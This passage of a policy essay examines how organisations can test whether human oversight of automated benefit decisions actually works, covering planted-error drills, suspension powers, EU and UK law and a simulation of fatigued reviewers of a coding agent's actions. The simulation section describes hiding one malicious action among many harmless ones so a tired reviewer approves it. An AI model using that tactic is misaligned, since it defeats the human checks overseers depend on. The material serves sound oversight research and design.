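- evidence that does not come from the software
- authority to stop the software as well as to reject its recommendations
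- enough time before harm occurs
- a safe state if nobody answers
- feedback on past decisions

An office can test all five without waiting for a family to lose its income.

### Evidence the software did not supply

From July 2027, California employers who rely primarily on an automated system's output to discipline or dismiss someone will first need a person to corroborate that output. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) points out that this person may be checking the output against the system's own data. For example, a manager who confirms a low productivity score by reading the log behind it has checked that the score matches the log, but not that the log is accurate.

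The caseworker is in the same position until they see a payslip or call the household. The office should therefore require anyone approving a stop to first check at least one source the software does not use.

Airport security has a way to test whether people use such evidence. Software inserts fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they caught each one. The EDPS suggests similar exercises for other supervisors. The benefits office could invent households and add mistaken recommendations about them to the caseworkers' queue. In half of these, the software should misread a correct record. In the other half, the payroll record itself should be wrong, so that only a payslip or a call, answered by a colleague, would reveal the mistake. Caseworkers who catch only the first kind are checking how the software used the record but not whether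 the record is correct.

The office needs to plant a fair number of errors to estimate how often caseworkers catch them. If caseworkers reject 45 of 60 planted errors, the rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 63 to 84 per cent. The office must also count the correct recommendations they reject, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Planted errors may keep caseworkers alert, so they may catch fewer errors once the office stops planting them.

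### Authority and time

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish jobcentres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An office can look for this problem by comparing how much work it takes to approve a recommendation and to reject one, and by checking what happened to the staff who rejected the most recommendations.

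A supervisor who can suspend the software can protect everyone it is assessing wrongly, not just the one household whose recommendation they reject. The Bank of England is exploring a similar power for financial markets, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Someone must be able to suspend the software without asking permission, and the organisation must decide beforehand what evidence justifies doing so and who may restart the system.

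A drill can test authority and time together. On an ordinary working day, a manager gives a caseworker evidence that the software is misreading a group of households, and times how long the recommendations take to stop. Staff should actually stop the software, because a drill that ends when the caseworker says "I would suspend it" won't reveal practical obstacles, such as nobody knowing the password.

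The office should judge the drills by the slow results. If staff finish 18 of 20 drills within three hours but take 14 hours in the other two, the average is at most about four hours. But if the next nightly run is eight hours away, staff still finish too late one time in ten.

The time needed for an ordinary review also depends on the question. The EDPS notes that a person can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is breaking the law.

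### When nobody answers, and afterwards

To test the safe state, the office can leave some invented recommendations unanswered, including over a public holiday, and check that the payments continue. It should also invent new applicants and check that their provisional payments start on time. Software may fail to refer cases it cannot handle to a person, so some test cases should contain contradictory income records that ought to trigger a referral.

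An auditor could test feedback by rechecking 50 stops from six months earlier and asking the caseworkers who approved them how those stops turned out. The office could also follow one successful appeal and count the days until the caseworker, the manager and the contractor learn why the original decision was wrong.

Caseworkers may reasonably see planted errors as a trap. The office should tell them that it plants errors, but not when, and should use the results to change the system before it considers disciplining anyone. Otherwise, caseworkers may protect their scores by rejecting anything that looks like a test.

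### Why more requests can make a system less safe

An organisation that fears mistakes may ask people to approve more decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) uses a simulation to show how this can backfire. The paper does not report a trial with human reviewers.

Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 42 of them safe and 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Simple rules and a language model scored the risk of each action. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead automatically. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, followed this formula:

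r(n) = max(0.2, 1 - 0.02 × max(0, n - C))

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request. From the 65th request onwards, reliability stays at 20 per cent.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
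| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the system sends too few actions to a human reviewer, dangerous ones go ahead without review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is tired by the time the dangerous ones arrive.

The formula also implies a rule for when an extra request does harm. Suppose a reviewer will reach the 20 per cent floor by the end of the day, and the system adds one more request at the start. The new request gets the reviewer's full attention, but every later request moves back one place. Together, the later requests lose 1 - 0.2 = 0.8 of a fully reliable review. The extra request therefore helps only if

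q > 0.8p

where q is the chance that the new action is dangerous and p is the average chance for the others. If one in ten of the other actions is dangerous, asking about an action with a 1 per cent chance of danger gains 0.01 catches and loses 0.08.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a cautious system that sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review let the attack through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that sent only 26 per cent stopped the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time against both systems.

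Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never rests, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. The labels are one person's judgement, and three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. These percentages are therefore not a sound basis for setting staffing levels. The direction of the effect is more credible, since the testers' rejection rate also fell as requests accumulated.

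In this simulation, an action goes ahead if nobody reviews it. The benefits office has an easier choice because a household keeps its payment if the software does not recommend stopping it. Dropping the weakest recommendations would give caseworkers less to review without wrongly stopping anyone's payment, although the office would miss some overpayments.

Adding a second reviewer can backfire in the same way. Two people who each independently catch 60 per cent of errors will together catch 84 per cent. But if the doubled workload cuts each person's rate to 35 per cent, they will together catch only 58 per cent, fewer than one reviewer caught before. They also need to work without seeing each other's answers, or the second may just agree with the first.

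### Twelve mistaken assumptions

In September 2025, the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a list of assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight, with a case illustrating each.

| Mistaken assumption | The case it gives |
| --- | --- |
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on Autopilot did not detect a white lorry against a bright sky |
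| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a tool's estimate of the risk of reoffending |
| Supervisors have the authority to decide | An advisory group on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change its use |
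| People and machines do better together | Pilots struggled to override MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX |
| Supervisors have the means to override | Polish jobcentre advisers could rarely change a classification in practice |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many cancer doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM Watson's bad advice |
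| Supervisors know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret scores for domestic violence risk |
| Supervisors are able to do it | The Tempe operator was watching her phone |
| Supervisors have suitable intentions | Robodebt staff processed debts under pressure to meet targets |

These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The Robodebt example also fits poorly. The EDPS describes staff who could have overridden the software but had the wrong priorities, whereas the department had designed the scheme to involve staff as little as possible.

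The EDPS counters these assumptions with four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to use both, and intentions that suit the role. These are close to Ashby's conditions but leave out the supervisor's model of the system. The EDPS's advice on training fills that gap by recommending that supervisors be taught how the system works and shown examples of its failures.

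### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

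The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the EU has since changed the timetable. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, gives December 2027 as the new deadline for most global companies. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt, which divided income by 26, would probably fall outside Article 14.

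Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. Under the first two, a person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the article to an €825 million fine against Uber.

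Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation has a reason to add a human reviewer to avoid the rule. A Dutch document, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The EU's Court of Justice further limited this way around the rule in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

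In the United Kingdom, a new Article 22C has given people similar safeguards against significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026. The safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that in recruitment a person must be meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, because an employer who reviews only the high scorers leaves the software to reject everyone else. Chambers reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

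People may still need protection from bad software even when a human has meaningfully reviewed their case. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty in British public law can help. In a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, the House of Lords required a minister to take reasonable steps to get the information he needed for his decision. Huq would extend this duty so that officials who depend substantially on an AI system must take reasonable steps to find out whether it is suitable and reliable. That would encourage agencies to test their software, but courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient.

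In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that existing protections are inadequate and states that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee says a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs permission, practical power and time to act on that view.

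The committee made 20 non-binding recommendations to the government. They include a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a duty to tell people when an organisation uses AI in ways that significantly affect them (summarised in Rijo (2026), *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The committee also criticised developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

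| Text | Goal | Power to act | Power to observe | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14 | Partly: reduce risks to health, safety and rights | Yes, but with no minimum time | Partly: the system's operation and output, but no independent evidence | Partly: the software, but not the household |
| Article 22 | No | Partly: a person can intervene, often after the decision | Partly: the affected person can give their view | No |
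| EDPS (advice only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through training |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights (recommendations only) | Partly: protect human rights | Not in its description of a reviewer | Yes: informed and independent | Partly: "informed" could include knowing the software's limits |

Article 14 does more to help the supervisor oversee the machine, while Article 22 does more to help the claimant be heard by the decision-maker. Under the GDPR, the cleaner might get to explain to someone that she is paid every four weeks, which is the evidence the caseworker lacked. Neither article requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

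### Review, audit or full automation?

Organisations put people in the loop for several reasons, such as correcting errors, explaining decisions or taking responsibility. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers against assuming that adding a person will combine human and machine strengths, because it can combine their weaknesses instead. An office that wants errors corrected can compare the benefits and costs of review with a simple inequality:

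e × d × H > (1 - e) × f × W + c

Here e is the software's error rate, d is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. H is the harm from a wrongful stop, W is the harm from wrongly continuing a payment, and c is the cost of a review, all in the same units. Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors and reject 5 per cent of correct recommendations. If the software is wrong 2 per cent of the time, review is worthwhile only if a wrongful stop is at least four times as bad as a wrongly continued payment, before counting the cost of the review. If the software is wrong 30 per cent of the time, review is worthwhile even if a wrongful stop is only a fifth as bad. The office still has to choose H and W, and claimants may value them differently from the finance ministry.

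**Strengthening the reviewer** is the best choice when reviewers know something that the software does not and have time to use it, as the American child protection workers did, but a poor choice when the software produces decisions faster than anyone can examine them. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important moments and help users regain their understanding of what an AI agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills.

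**Agencies should first show that oversight works.** The policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the policies often rely on people to do things that, the evidence suggests, people cannot do reliably, so the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could review the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead.

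Green's proposal suits a government agency whose mistakes could ruin people and that has not yet bought its software, since it can still decide not to buy. A planted-error test in a pilot office could supply some of the evidence. The proposal's weakness is that evidence goes out of date when the supplier changes the software or the agency raises caseloads, so the agency would have to repeat the tests. A small council may be unable to pay for them, so councils that use the same tool in the same way have a reason to share results.

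**The organisation should be accountable whatever the reviewer does.** *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggest that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. This makes most sense for fast systems such as trading software, because no reviewer could keep up, but the firm can still set limits in advance and pay for any losses. Holding the firm accountable also removes the temptation to hire a reviewer mainly to take the blame.

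Accountability is less effective if nobody notices the harm, for example when wrongly refused claimants do not appeal. Someone inside the organisation also has to answer for the system. Rundle (2026) argues in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that this responsibility is not yet clear for senior managers in finance. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when AI agents from several organisations interact, a failure may fall outside any single organisation's controls.

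An organisation can automate a decision fully and assign people to audits and appeals. British law is moving in this direction. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes some restrictions and allows full automation for important tasks in the public interest. Full automation with audits and appeals is the better choice when tests show that software alone makes fewer harmful errors than software with a reviewer, and when the organisation can find and reverse the remaining errors. People who would have approved decisions in a hurry can then examine a random sample properly.

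An audit is better at measuring the system's overall error rate than at protecting any one person. If an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Among 20,000 stops, that could still mean wrong decisions for nearly 200 families. The EDPS says that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and does nothing for people outside the sample. It therefore recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the software is unsure.

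A benefits office can supervise some decisions more closely than others. It could let software restore or increase a payment automatically, since a mistake would cost money but leave no family without food. Before stopping a payment, it could require a caseworker to see a payslip or speak to the household. If tests with deliberately planted errors showed that caseworkers still missed too many mistakes, the office should have the software recommend stopping fewer payments or abandon the tool, because requiring another signature would not give anyone better evidence.
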